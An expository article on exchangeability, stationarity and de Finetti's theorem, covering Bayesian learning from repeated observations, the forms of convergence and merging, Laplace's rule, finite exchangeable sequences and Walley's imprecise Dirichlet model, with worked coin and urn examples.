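# Exchangeability, stationarity and when repeated observations can sharpen beliefs

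## What does it mean for observations to sharpen a belief?

Exchangeability and stationarity are conditions that probabilists place on sequences of observations, such as coin tosses, daily rainfall or quarterly growth figures. Each makes precise the idea that the future will resemble the past. They matter to the theory of learning because a record of past cases is evidence about the next case only if the cases are connected in some way. Someone who has watched a thousand tosses of one bent coin knows a good deal about toss 1,001, but she can infer less from the same record if somebody might have swapped the coin in the meantime.

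Most of the theory is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner states its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in.

### One coin, two priors

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability: someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 thinks rain somewhat less likely than not. The credences a learner holds before taking in some data are her prior, and those she holds afterwards are her posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

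P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads. Ada's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Ben suspects that the coin favours tails, and his prior is proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁷, which would be Ada's posterior after one head and seven tails. They then see ten tosses, seven of which are heads. Given θ, the probability of that exact sequence is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so Ada's posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³ and Ben's to θ⁸(1 − θ)¹⁰.

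Ada and Ben can each bet on the next toss without settling on a value of θ. Each averages θ over the posterior to get the predictive probability, which is the probability a learner gives to the next observation given those already seen. This is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) for Ada and (heads + 2)/(tosses + 10) for Ben.

| Probability of heads on the next toss | Before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
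|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Ben | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.695 |
| Gap | 0.300 | 0.217 | 0.005 |

After ten tosses, Ada's and Ben's predictive probabilities are on opposite sides of 0.5. After a thousand, they differ by half a percentage point, and each person is also surer about the coin's bias, θ. The standard deviation of Ada's credences over θ falls from 0.29 to 0.13 after ten tosses and 0.014 after a thousand, when Ben's is also 0.014. Fortini and Petrone (2024) stress in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that the predictive probability is a rule for learning. It does not describe the physical mechanism behind the next toss, so Ada's 0.667 reflects her information and need not equal the coin's bias.

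### Beliefs without a single number

It is hard to justify Ada starting at 0.5 rather than 0.4. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates this with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds fifty black and fifty white marbles, so a credence of 0.5 in drawing black is plainly right. The second holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio. There is no information about the colours in the third. A learner who treats all the possibilities as equally likely will have a credence of 0.5 in drawing black from the third urn if she divides them into "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if she divides them by the eleven basic colour words of English. With either credence, she seems to be claiming evidence that she does not have.

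One response is to replace the single probability with a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent an imprecise state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any function in the set gives it, its upper probability is the largest, and the imprecision is the difference between them. (Strictly, the lower and upper probabilities are the greatest lower bound and least upper bound, since an infinite set of probabilities may have no smallest or largest value.) Suppose Clara cannot choose between Ada's prior and Ben's, so she keeps both. Her lower probability of heads on the first toss is 0.2, her upper probability is 0.5 and her imprecision is 0.3.

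Clara learns by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately and dropping any member that gave the evidence probability zero. The bottom row of the table therefore also shows her imprecision.

Evidence does not always narrow a credal set. It can even widen the range of probabilities that the set gives an event, which is called dilation. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) works through a standard example. A set has two members, which give an event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Under both, a coin is fair and its toss is independent of G. Let A be the event that either the coin lands heads and G occurs, or it lands tails and G does not. Both members give A a probability of exactly 0.5 before the toss. If the coin lands heads, A is true just when G is, so the probabilities of A become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, A is true just when G is false, so they become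 0.9 and 0.1. A precise belief about A therefore becomes very imprecise whatever the learner sees. However, the greatest disagreement between the two members over any event is 0.8 both before and after the toss, which has only carried their disagreement about G over to A. In other cases a set fails to narrow however much evidence arrives, which philosophers call belief inertia.

Observations sharpen a belief when they make it more precise or bring it closer to the probabilities that govern the process. Precision is different from confidence about the outcome. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence in heads of exactly 0.5 but no idea how the coin will land. Further tosses should not push her credence towards 0 or 1, because a good learner ends up at 0.5 when that is the true probability.

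A sharp credence can also rest on little evidence. Ada's first 0.5 is as precise as the 0.5 she would hold after 50 heads in 100 tosses, but one more head would move the first to 0.667 and the second only to 0.505. Philosophers distinguish the weight of evidence, which is how much there is, from its balance, which is the way it points. A credal set can sometimes represent differences in weight, with 0.5 for a coin known to be fair and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for a coin about which the learner knows nothing. Vallinder discusses a case where it does not, due to the philosopher James Joyce, in which somebody picks a coin from an urn where every coin of bias α has a partner of bias 1 − α. By symmetry, every admissible member of the set gives heads 0.5, although the chosen coin might have any bias. This agreement rests on little evidence, and one toss can end it. If the coin lands heads,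 a member on which all the coins are fair stays at 0.5 for the next toss, while a member on which half are two-headed and half two-tailed moves to 1.

### Three things called convergence

Ada's thousand tosses caused several changes at once, and the literature calls each of them "convergence". In other cases, some of these changes occur without the others, so they need separate names.

A posterior concentrates when, as data accumulate, every interval around the true value of the parameter θ, however small, eventually holds nearly all of the learner's credence. Statisticians call such a posterior consistent. It can concentrate without giving the exact value positive probability. Ada's credence in any single value of θ starts at zero and is still zero after a million tosses.

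Merging compares the learner's predictions with those of an observer who has seen the same history and also knows the true process. The learner's beliefs merge with the truth if the gap between the two sets of predictive probabilities shrinks to zero for almost every sequence the process can produce. In the coin case, the observer always gives heads probability θ. The frequency of heads approaches θ by the law of large numbers, so Ada's prediction, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), does too. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) point out in *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition* that convergence is rarely this easy to see, because a Bayesian prediction generally depends on the whole observed past in a complicated way.

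For that reason, much of the theory works with weak merging, which allows exceptions as long as they become increasingly rare. Formally, the average gap over the first n periods must go to zero as n grows. Suppose a learner predicts perfectly except at periods 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where she is off by 0.5. Her gap never settles at zero, so she fails to merge. She still merges weakly, because her errors become so rare (seven in the first million periods) that her average gap goes to zero. Weak merging is enough for many purposes. Al-Najjar and Shmaya note that a sufficiently patient decision maker whose beliefs merge weakly with the truth will earn, on average, almost as much as the best possible strategy would. It would not be enough for someone whose outcome depended on the exceptional periods.

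A stronger notion, from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, requires predictions to be close over the entire infinite future, not just the next few observations. Ada never achieves this, because someone who knows θ is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will equal θ exactly, while Ada always gives that event probability zero.

The remaining sense is agreement within a credal set. Its members start apart and end up close together, so a single agent's imprecise beliefs approach a single probability function. Writers often call this "merging of opinions" too, which is confusing because it doesn't require anyone to know the truth. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, by Stewart and Nielsen, sets out the main results. Blackwell and Dubins proved that two learners who see the same growing evidence will almost surely come to agree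 about everything the evidence bears on, provided that they give probability zero to the same events. In 1990, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended this to credal sets made up of all the mixtures of finitely many priors. No two mixtures can be further apart than the two most distant of the original priors, so once those priors agree, the whole set does. This result covers Clara's two priors and all their mixtures, but a set that needs infinitely many priors to generate it may not reach agreement.

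Observers can come to agree and still be wrong. Suppose the "coin" is a device that alternates heads and tails forever. After 1,000 tosses, Ada's probability of heads is 0.500 and Ben's is 0.497, so Clara's imprecision has almost vanished. Yet an observer who knew the device would predict every toss with certainty. Ada's and Ben's priors both treat the tosses as independent once θ is fixed, so both give probability zero to a sequence that alternates forever. Theorems that guarantee convergence "almost surely" allow it to fail on such sequences. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, discusses a complaint by the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman that the classical theorems establish only what Bayesian learners must expect of themselves. Learners are certain that they will converge to the truth because they give probability zero to the sequences on which they would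 fail.

Concentration can also occur without merging, as an example with a fair coin shows. In *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) consider a learner who treats the whole infinite sequence of heads and tails as her "parameter", so that anyone who knew its value would know every toss in advance. The learner begins with her credence spread evenly over all sequences, and each toss rules out half of those that remain. After ten tosses, the remaining sequences are those with the right first ten entries, which had 1/1,024 of the original probability. After twenty, they account for less than a millionth. Her posterior concentrates on the true sequence, as consistency requires.

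Her predictions never improve. Half of the sequences consistent with the first n tosses continue with heads and half with tails, so she gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, while someone who knew the parameter would give it 0 or 1. All she has learned about the parameter is the list of tosses she has already seen.

A learner can also predict well without ever identifying the parameter. Suppose the parameter has two values that are just labels for the same fair coin. From the first toss on, the learner predicts as well as someone who knows the correct label, but she will never find out which label is correct. So the claim that a learner will "identify the true parameter" is of little use until we know what the parameter is. For a coin of unknown bias, θ is a good choice because observation can reveal it and, once it is known, the earlier tosses add nothing to the forecast. *Bayesian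 Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (1999), the published version of the work by Jackson and his co-authors, defines a natural parameter by these two properties: it is learnable and sufficient for prediction.

### Independent, exchangeable and stationary sequences

A sequence is i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed, if every observation has the same probability distribution and learning some observations does not change the probabilities of the others. Tosses of a coin known to land heads 70% of the time are i.i.d., because the probability of heads is 0.7 whatever came before. The tosses of Ada's coin are not i.i.d. for her, because one head raises her probability of another from 0.5 to 0.667. Each toss carries information about θ, and so about the other tosses, even though they do not physically influence each other. If she treated them as independent,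 her probability for the next toss would be the same after any history, so she would learn nothing, as Fortini and Petrone observe.

Ada's sequence is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint probability. She gives heads-heads-tails the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails-heads-heads 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, also 1/12. For a given number of tosses, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains. De Finetti's theorem connects judgements of this kind with an unknown i.i.d. law. Weather that tends to persist is not exchangeable. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely on the first day, and each day repeats the last with probability 0.9. Then sun-sun-rain-rain has probability 0.0405 and sun-rain-sun-rain has probability 0.0005, though both contain two days of each.

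That weather is nevertheless stationary because its probabilities stay the same when the starting time shifts. Three sunny days in a row are as likely in one week as in any other. A machine whose daily chance of failure climbs from 1% to 5% as it wears out is not stationary. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable and every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary, so each condition is weaker than the one before. A theorem in *Exchangeable Processes* states that a stationary process is exchangeable exactly when the predictions after any history depend only on how often each outcome has occurred. The weather example fails this condition because its predictions depend on yesterday's weather.

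Weaker conditions hold for more real processes, but they guarantee the learner less. The question is what kind of convergence a learner can count on when the order of observations carries no information, what kind remains when each outcome depends on earlier ones, and whether any remains when the process itself can change.

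## Why does ignoring the order of observations let a Bayesian learn?

Someone who thinks the order of her observations carries no information is committed, with one kind of exception, to learning from their frequencies. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this in a paper for the 1928 International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, trace the idea to Jules Haag, who presented a definition and an incomplete proof at the 1924 congress in Toronto.

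De Finetti first described the kind of series he had in mind, one in which the order of the results carries no information (Alvarez-Melis and Broderick, 2015, *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*). If a person always throws a coin in the same way, any two arrangements of the same number of heads and tails are equally likely, even if the coin is biased. He left out series whose order is informative, such as shots at a target by someone who improves with practice and then tires, rainy days that come in spells, and the days on which a neighbour shaves, which are fairly regularly spaced.

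### De Finetti's theorem

Take an infinite sequence of yes/no outcomes, written as ones and zeros, and suppose that a learner's probabilities for it are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, there is exactly one probability distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence of n outcomes containing k ones,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the outcomes are independent tosses of a coin with bias θ. The integral averages this probability over θ, weighted by F. An exchangeable learner therefore assigns the same probabilities as someone who believes she is tossing a coin of fixed but unknown bias, with prior F for that bias. Statisticians call such an average of i.i.d. distributions a mixture.

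Ada's beliefs correspond to a uniform F. Her probability for heads-heads-tails is the integral of θ²(1 − θ), which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Multiplying her successive predictions gave the same figure.

Every mixture is exchangeable, since the formula depends on the sequence only through k and n. Less obviously, every exchangeable belief about an infinite sequence is a mixture. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, stresses that the prior is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. If a person's probabilities for the sequences she might observe ignore order, she has a prior, even if she has never thought about biases or priors.

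Poirier also calculates that judging ten coin tosses exchangeable reduces the number of probabilities needed to fully specify beliefs about them from 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 to ten. These ten are the probabilities of one head in one toss, two heads in two, and so on up to ten heads in ten.

The theorem extends well beyond coins. In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved it for observations of a very general kind, including measurements on a continuous scale. An unknown distribution Q replaces the coin's unknown bias, and the learner's probabilities are those of someone who thinks the observations are independent draws from Q and has a prior over Q. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, reports that Hewitt and Savage knew of no space of observations important in applied science that their result did not cover, although mathematicians have since built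 artificial ones. The general version is harder to apply in practice. A prior for a coin is a distribution over one number, but Poirier points out that hardly anyone can state their prior over all possible distributions on the real line.

### Where the coin comes from

The proof is easiest to follow with an urn. Suppose that a learner regards the first N tosses as exchangeable. Then all sequences with the same number of heads, j, are equally probable for her. If she knew only j, her beliefs about the tosses would match her beliefs about emptying an urn of j red balls and N − j black ones, one at a time without replacement. Since she doesn't know j, she is in the position of someone drawing from an urn of unknown make-up, and the argument so far involves no approximation.

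The first m draws from a very large urn are almost the same with or without replacement. The only difference is that drawing with replacement can produce the same ball twice. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and with replacement each pair picks the same ball with probability 1/N, so the probability of any repeat is at most m(m − 1)/(2N). For ten draws from an urn of a million balls, this is 45 in a million. Draws with replacement are independent, and each is red with probability j/N, like tosses of a coin with that bias. The learner's probability for any event in the first ten draws is therefore within 0.000045 of what it would be if she were tossing a coin whose unknown bias was j/N.

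Because the sequence is infinite, N can be as large as we like. The learner's probabilities for the first ten tosses do not depend on N, and the error shrinks to zero as N grows. Her probabilities for the fraction j/N approach a limiting distribution, which is F. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, give the full argument, which they credit to Heath and Sudderth. They also show why F is unique. The probability that the first m tosses all land heads is the average of θᵐ under F, and these averages, taken for every m, determine a distribution between 0 and 1.

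The "bias" in the theorem is therefore the fraction of red balls in an enormous urn, or the long-run frequency of heads. For every N, Ada thinks each number of heads from 0 to N is equally probable, so she treats every make-up of the urn as equally likely.

### Why forecasts and frequencies meet

Before any learning can take place, there has to be a long-run frequency to learn. Exchangeability supplies one. Let p₁ be the learner's probability of heads on any one toss and p₂ her probability that two given tosses both land heads. A short calculation shows that the expected squared difference between the frequency in the first n tosses and the frequency in the first N, for N larger than n, is

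(p₁ − p₂)(1/n − 1/N).

For Ada, p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1/3, so the typical gap between the frequency after 100 tosses and the frequency at any later time is at most about 0.04. After 10,000 tosses, it is at most about 0.004. De Finetti proved the stronger statement that the frequency converges with probability one. If the coin had a known bias, Ada could name the limit beforehand. Here she is certain that the frequency of heads will converge but doesn't know to what value, and F describes her beliefs about that value.

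Her forecast for the next toss is the average of θ over her posterior, which is the expected value of this limit given what she has seen. In de Finetti's version of the argument, she gives each future toss the same probability of heads, and this probability must therefore equal the proportion of heads she expects among those tosses.

A sequence of expectations of this kind must converge. Before each toss, the forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. After seven heads in ten tosses, Ada's forecast is 2/3. Another head, which she thinks has a probability of 2/3, would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The weighted average of 9/13 and 8/13 is 2/3. If the average were higher or lower than her current forecast, she would expect her forecast to move in that direction, and she should already have moved it.

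Probabilists call a sequence with this property a martingale. The expected squares of all its revisions add up to no more than the variance of the prior. Ada's prior has a variance of 1/12. Her first toss moves her forecast up or down by 1/6, and the square of that revision, 1/36, is already a third of the maximum. This limit rules out endless large revisions, and Joseph Doob made the idea rigorous by proving that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges with probability one.

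The forecasts converge to the expected value of θ given the entire infinite sequence. That sequence determines θ, which is its limiting frequency, so the forecasts and the observed frequency converge to the same number. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, uses this argument to present exchangeability as the clearest case in which a forecaster's probabilities and long-run frequencies agree.

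The learner doesn't strictly need exchangeability. Fortini and Petrone describe a result of Patrizia Berti and colleagues in which the order of past observations may affect the forecast, as long as, after any history, the learner gives each future observation, taken singly, the same probabilities. Her forecasts are then still a martingale and converge to the same limit as the frequencies. Such beliefs become exchangeable only in the long run.

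### Laplace's rule

With a uniform prior, the forecast has a simple form. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of another head is the integral of θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by the integral of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the ratio works out as

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. It is a weighted average of the observed frequency k/n, with weight n/(n + 2), and the starting forecast of 1/2, with weight 2/(n + 2). Ada's prior counts for as much as two extra tosses, one of each kind. Ben's rule, (k + 2)/(n + 10), has the same structure, but his prior counts for ten extra tosses, two of them heads, so his forecast moved more slowly. Ada's forecast is always within 1/(n + 2) of the observed frequency.

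The rule behaves in an interesting way when every toss so far has landed heads.

| Heads in a row so far | Probability that the next toss is heads | Probability that the same number again are all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.502 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.500 |

After a thousand heads, Ada is almost certain that the next toss will be heads, but she thinks it barely more likely than not that the next thousand will all be heads. She gives zero probability to the coin landing heads forever, because her uniform prior gives zero probability to the single value θ = 1. A learner who wants to confirm strict generalisations like this one must give θ = 1 a positive probability from the start.

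Laplace's formula, which de Finetti said people had "frequently used (and even abused)", is exact only for the uniform prior. Other priors lead to other rules. Suppose someone gives probability one half to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half evenly over all the biases. After seven heads in ten she forecasts 0.573, compared with Ada's 0.667, because the record is still compatible with a fair coin. After 700 heads in 1,000 it no longer is, and both forecast 0.700. Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker proved in 1979 that only beta distributions, such as Ada's and Ben's priors, always give forecasts that are a weighted average of the starting forecast and the observed frequency, with weights fixed by the prior and the number of tosses.

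### What the prior has to cover

The exception mentioned at the outset is a learner who is certain of the bias. If F puts all its weight on θ = 0.5, the forecast is 0.5 after any record, including a thousand heads in a row. Her probabilities are exchangeable, and they converge in the trivial sense that they never change. Fortini and Petrone mention this case as a warning against mistaking fast convergence for good learning. De Finetti showed that it is the only such exception. If observing a success leaves a learner's beliefs about the sequence unchanged, she must have been certain of a single bias.

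A Bayesian can still become confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose she is sure that a coin's bias towards heads is either 0.3 or 0.6 and thinks the two equally likely, but the true bias is 0.7. Every ten tosses with seven heads multiply her odds in favour of 0.6 by about 24. After twenty tosses with fourteen heads, she is more than 99.8% sure that the bias is 0.6. If the coin keeps landing heads 70% of the time, she grows more confident in 0.6, the better of her two false hypotheses, and her forecast stays near 0.6 however long she watches.

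Bayes' rule can raise a tiny credence but not a credence of zero, so the learner needs to give the value 0.7 some credence before she sees any tosses. Even one in a million is enough. Suppose she splits the rest between the other two values, and 70% of tosses land heads. The odds of 0.7 against 0.6 then grow by a factor of about 1.24 every ten tosses. After roughly 610 tosses, 0.7 overtakes 0.6, and from then on her credence concentrates on 0.7, the true value.

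A continuous prior must give some probability to every interval around the true bias, however narrow. Ada's prior does this for every possible bias. De Finetti's version of the condition refers only to the data. If the observed frequency stays at f over a long enough series, the learner's forecasts tend to f, unless her prior gives zero probability to some interval around f. This holds even if the series does not come from anything like a coin. With the device that alternates heads and tails, Ada correctly learns that half the tosses land heads, but she wrongly believes that there is nothing else to find out.

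None of this contradicts the theorem that forecasts converge to the limiting frequency with probability one, because the probability in the theorem is the learner's own. The learner who considered only 0.3 and 0.6 was certain that the frequency would settle at one of those values. We can conclude that she will approach the truth only if we also assume that her prior covers it.

### When the series must end

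De Finetti's theorem also needs a sequence that could continue forever. If two balls, one red and one black, are drawn from an urn without replacement, red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but they are not a mixture of i.i.d. draws. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) explains why with an argument from Diaconis. In such a mixture, where θ is the chance of red on each draw, the probability of two reds is the average of θ² and the probability of two blacks is the average of (1 − θ)². Neither outcome can occur, so both averages would have to be zero, and θ would have to be both 0 and 1 with certainty, which is impossible.

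In this urn, drawing a red ball makes another red less likely. That cannot happen in a mixture of coins, where the probability of two heads is the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average of θ. If a learner is unsure of a coin's bias, a head makes her expect more heads, whereas a red ball from an urn whose contents she knows leaves fewer reds to draw. The two draws from this urn also cannot be the start of a longer exchangeable series in the same two colours, because they never match. Among any three draws in two colours, at least two must match, and exchangeability gives every pair the same probability of matching, so that probability must be above zero.

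With more than two possible outcomes, the difference can be very large. Vovk's example amounts to drawing tickets numbered 1 to N from a hat until none are left. The draws are exchangeable, and the numbers are certain to all be different. For independent draws from any one distribution, the probability that N draws produce each number exactly once is at most N!/Nᴺ, which is about 0.006 when N is 7. Vovk notes that Andrei Kolmogorov, who laid the modern foundations of probability theory, thought infinite sequences had no place in discussions of its real-world applications, since nobody ever observes one.

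A short stretch of a long finite exchangeable series behaves almost like a stretch of an infinite one. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the difference. If n observations are exchangeable and each has c possible values, some mixture of i.i.d. laws gives every event involving the first k observations a probability within ck/n of the learner's. Whatever the number of possible values, some mixture comes within k(k − 1)/2n. The bounds in the paper are twice as large, 2ck/n and k(k − 1)/n, because they define distance as twice the largest disagreement about the probability of any event.

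An inspector tests ten machine parts from a batch of 1,000 that she regards as exchangeable. Each part either works or does not, so c is 2, and the first bound is 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02. If she treats the ten results as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with a suitable prior, her probability for any event concerning them will be off by at most two percentage points.

| Observations used | Largest error with two outcomes, 2k/n | Largest error with any number of outcomes, k(k − 1)/2n |
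|---|---|---|
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 100 of 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.495 |
| 10 of 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.000045 |

The right-hand bound also applies to yes/no outcomes, so the inspector can use the smaller of the two bounds. They differ greatly in the third row, where a hundred yes/no results from a series of 10,000 are still close to coin tosses, but the right-hand bound allows an error of almost one half.

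Diaconis and Freedman showed that neither rate can be improved. Ten numbered tickets drawn from 1,000 with replacement include a repeat with probability about 0.044, whereas a repeat is impossible without replacement. This difference is close to the general bound of 0.045. For two colours, *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) quotes their result for an urn that is half red and half black, where the gap between the two ways of drawing grows roughly in proportion to the fraction sampled. The inspector should therefore stop treating the parts as coin tosses once she has tested a large fraction of the batch. If she knew that exactly 500 parts were faulty and had tested 999, she would know the state of the last one for certain, which she could not if the parts were tosses of a coin of unknown bias.

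### A fact about the learner

For de Finetti, exchangeability described what an agent knows, and probability was always somebody's degree of belief, a view he put in the slogan "Probability does not exist." So he did not take the theorem to show that exchangeable coin tosses must have a fixed bias behind them, though it is natural to read it that way.

Fortini and Petrone illustrate the view with draws, with replacement, from an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown. The agent's probabilities are the same as if somebody had first chosen the contents at random according to the prior. In the mathematics, this random choice represents the agent's uncertainty, not something that happened to the urn.

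Two people can watch the same tosses and disagree about whether they are exchangeable. Suppose one of them saw the tosser switch coins after toss 50. To her, ten heads before the switch and ten heads after it are evidence about different coins, so their order matters. The other didn't notice the switch and treats all the tosses alike. Neither is misusing the evidence she has. Poirier quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who describes exchangeability as a confession by the observer that she cannot tell the observations apart. Oddly, this means that the less someone knows about a series, the more readily she will judge it exchangeable, and the more firmly she will expect her forecasts to converge. Whether anything other than ignorance justifies that expectation is a separate question.

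An urn scheme studied by the mathematician George Pólya shows that different mechanisms can lead to the same beliefs about what will be observed. The urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. After k reds in n draws, the urn holds k + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the probability of red on the next draw is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. The draws are exchangeable, and their probabilities are the same as Ada's for her coin. But the coin has a fixed bias and its tosses don't affect each other, whereas each draw from the urn changes its contents and so the chances of all later draws. Somebody who shared Ada's uniform prior and saw only the sequence of colours or faces could never tell which mechanism had produced it.

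## How fast do imprecise beliefs narrow when observations are exchangeable?

A learner with imprecise beliefs can also judge that the order of her observations carries no information. This means being willing to swap, at no charge, any two bets that differ only in the order of the observations. For example, she will swap a ticket that pays £1 if two tosses land heads then tails for one that pays £1 if they land tails then heads, and vice versa. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2009) explains that being willing to make all such swaps is equivalent to every member of her credal set being exchangeable.

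A learner may give two orderings the same lower and upper probabilities without treating the tosses as exchangeable. Suppose her set contains two priors. One gives heads-tails a probability of 0.6 and tails-heads 0.2, and the other reverses these figures. Both sequences then have a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6, but she doesn't regard the order as irrelevant. She doesn't know which order is more likely. Clara, who kept both Ada's prior and Ben's, does treat the tosses as exchangeable, because Ada and Ben both do.

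De Finetti's theorem carries over to credal sets. De Cooman and colleagues prove that beliefs about N exchangeable observations match beliefs about emptying an urn of N balls, with a credal set representing the learner's uncertainty about the contents. If the sequence is infinite and each observation has finitely many possible values, she reasons like someone tossing a coin or die of unknown bias θ, with a set M of priors for θ in place of the single prior F. For an event A about the first n observations,

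lower probability of A = minimum, over all F in M, of ∫ P(A | θ) dF(θ),

and the upper probability is the corresponding maximum. They also prove that her lower and upper expectations for any continuous function of the observed frequency settle down as the number of tosses grows. However, these are expectations that she holds before seeing the tosses, and the result does not imply that the tosses will narrow her beliefs. M might contain every possible prior, in which case, as we will see, she learns nothing about the next toss. How fast she learns depends on which priors M contains.

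### Walley's bag of marbles

The best-known choice of M is the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM). Walley (1996) introduced it with an example in which marbles are drawn, with replacement, from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. The first six marbles are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the task is to find the probability that the next one is red.

It helps to start with a single prior. Ada's prior counted for two extra tosses, one of them heads, and Ben's for ten, two of them heads. A Dirichlet prior does the same for any number of categories. It counts for s imaginary observations, of which a fraction tⱼ fall in category j. The fractions add up to 1, and the imaginary counts need not be whole numbers. After N real observations, nⱼ of them in category j, the probability that the next one falls in category j is

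(nⱼ + s·tⱼ)/(N + s).

The IDM fixes s and includes every Dirichlet prior with that s, whatever its fractions. The probability is smallest as tⱼ approaches 0 and largest as tⱼ approaches 1, so the interval for category j runs from

nⱼ/(N + s) to (nⱼ + s)/(N + s),

and its width is s/(N + s).

Before the first draw, the interval for red runs from 0 to 1. After the six draws, with s = 2, it runs from 1/8 to 3/8. The lower end is the frequency of red if we add two imaginary marbles of other colours to the record, and the upper end is the frequency if we add two imaginary reds. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision. Here the width falls from 1 to 1/2 after two draws, 1/4 after six and 1/50 after 98, whatever colours are drawn.

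The formula does not depend on the number of possible colours. This was one of Walley's aims, since someone who knows nothing about a bag cannot list the colours in it. By contrast, a uniform prior over K colours gives red a probability of 2/(6 + K) after the six draws, which is 0.25 if the learner distinguishes only "red" and "not red" but 0.118 if she uses the eleven basic colour words of English. In the IDM, merging two categories adds their imaginary observations as well as their real ones and leaves s unchanged, so the interval for red is the same under either description.

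### Imprecision and statistical error

The width of the IDM's interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N once N is much larger than s. Ordinary statistical uncertainty about a proportion shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. The last column below gives the approximate width of a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion near one half.

| Draws | Width of the IDM's interval (s = 2) | Width of a 95% confidence interval |
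|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 998 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| 9,998 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The widths in the IDM column show how much the forecast still depends on the choice of prior. Each prior counts as s imaginary observations regardless of N, the number of real ones, so its share of the total falls like 1/N. The widths in the confidence interval column reflect chance variation in the sample, which averages out more slowly.

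After 49 reds in 98 draws, the IDM's interval for the probability that the next marble is red is only 0.49 to 0.51. Yet a bag in which 45% of the marbles are red would produce at least 49 reds almost one time in five. The interval is therefore not a margin of error for the proportion of red marbles in the bag. Each member of the credal set still represents uncertainty about that proportion by spreading credence over its possible values.

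Answers to other questions about the same data can remain very imprecise. In an example of Bernard's, s is 1 and an outcome has not occurred in 100 trials. The probability that it occurs on the next trial lies between 0 and 1/101, but the probability that its chance exceeds one in a thousand ranges from 0 to 0.905. The lower bound comes from priors with almost no imaginary observations of the outcome, which leave the learner nearly certain that its chance is almost zero. The upper bound comes from a prior with one imaginary occurrence, under which 100 trials are too few to rule out a chance of a few in a thousand.

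### How large should s be?

A learner with a very small s draws strong conclusions from very few observations. If s is 0.01, a single red marble makes the probability of another red at least 0.99, and six draws without a yellow marble make the probability of yellow at most 0.002. In the limit as s goes to zero, the forecast is the observed frequency, as it is under a prior proposed by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Colours that have not yet appeared then have a probability of zero. In the limit as s goes to infinity, the interval stays at 0 to 1 however many marbles are drawn.

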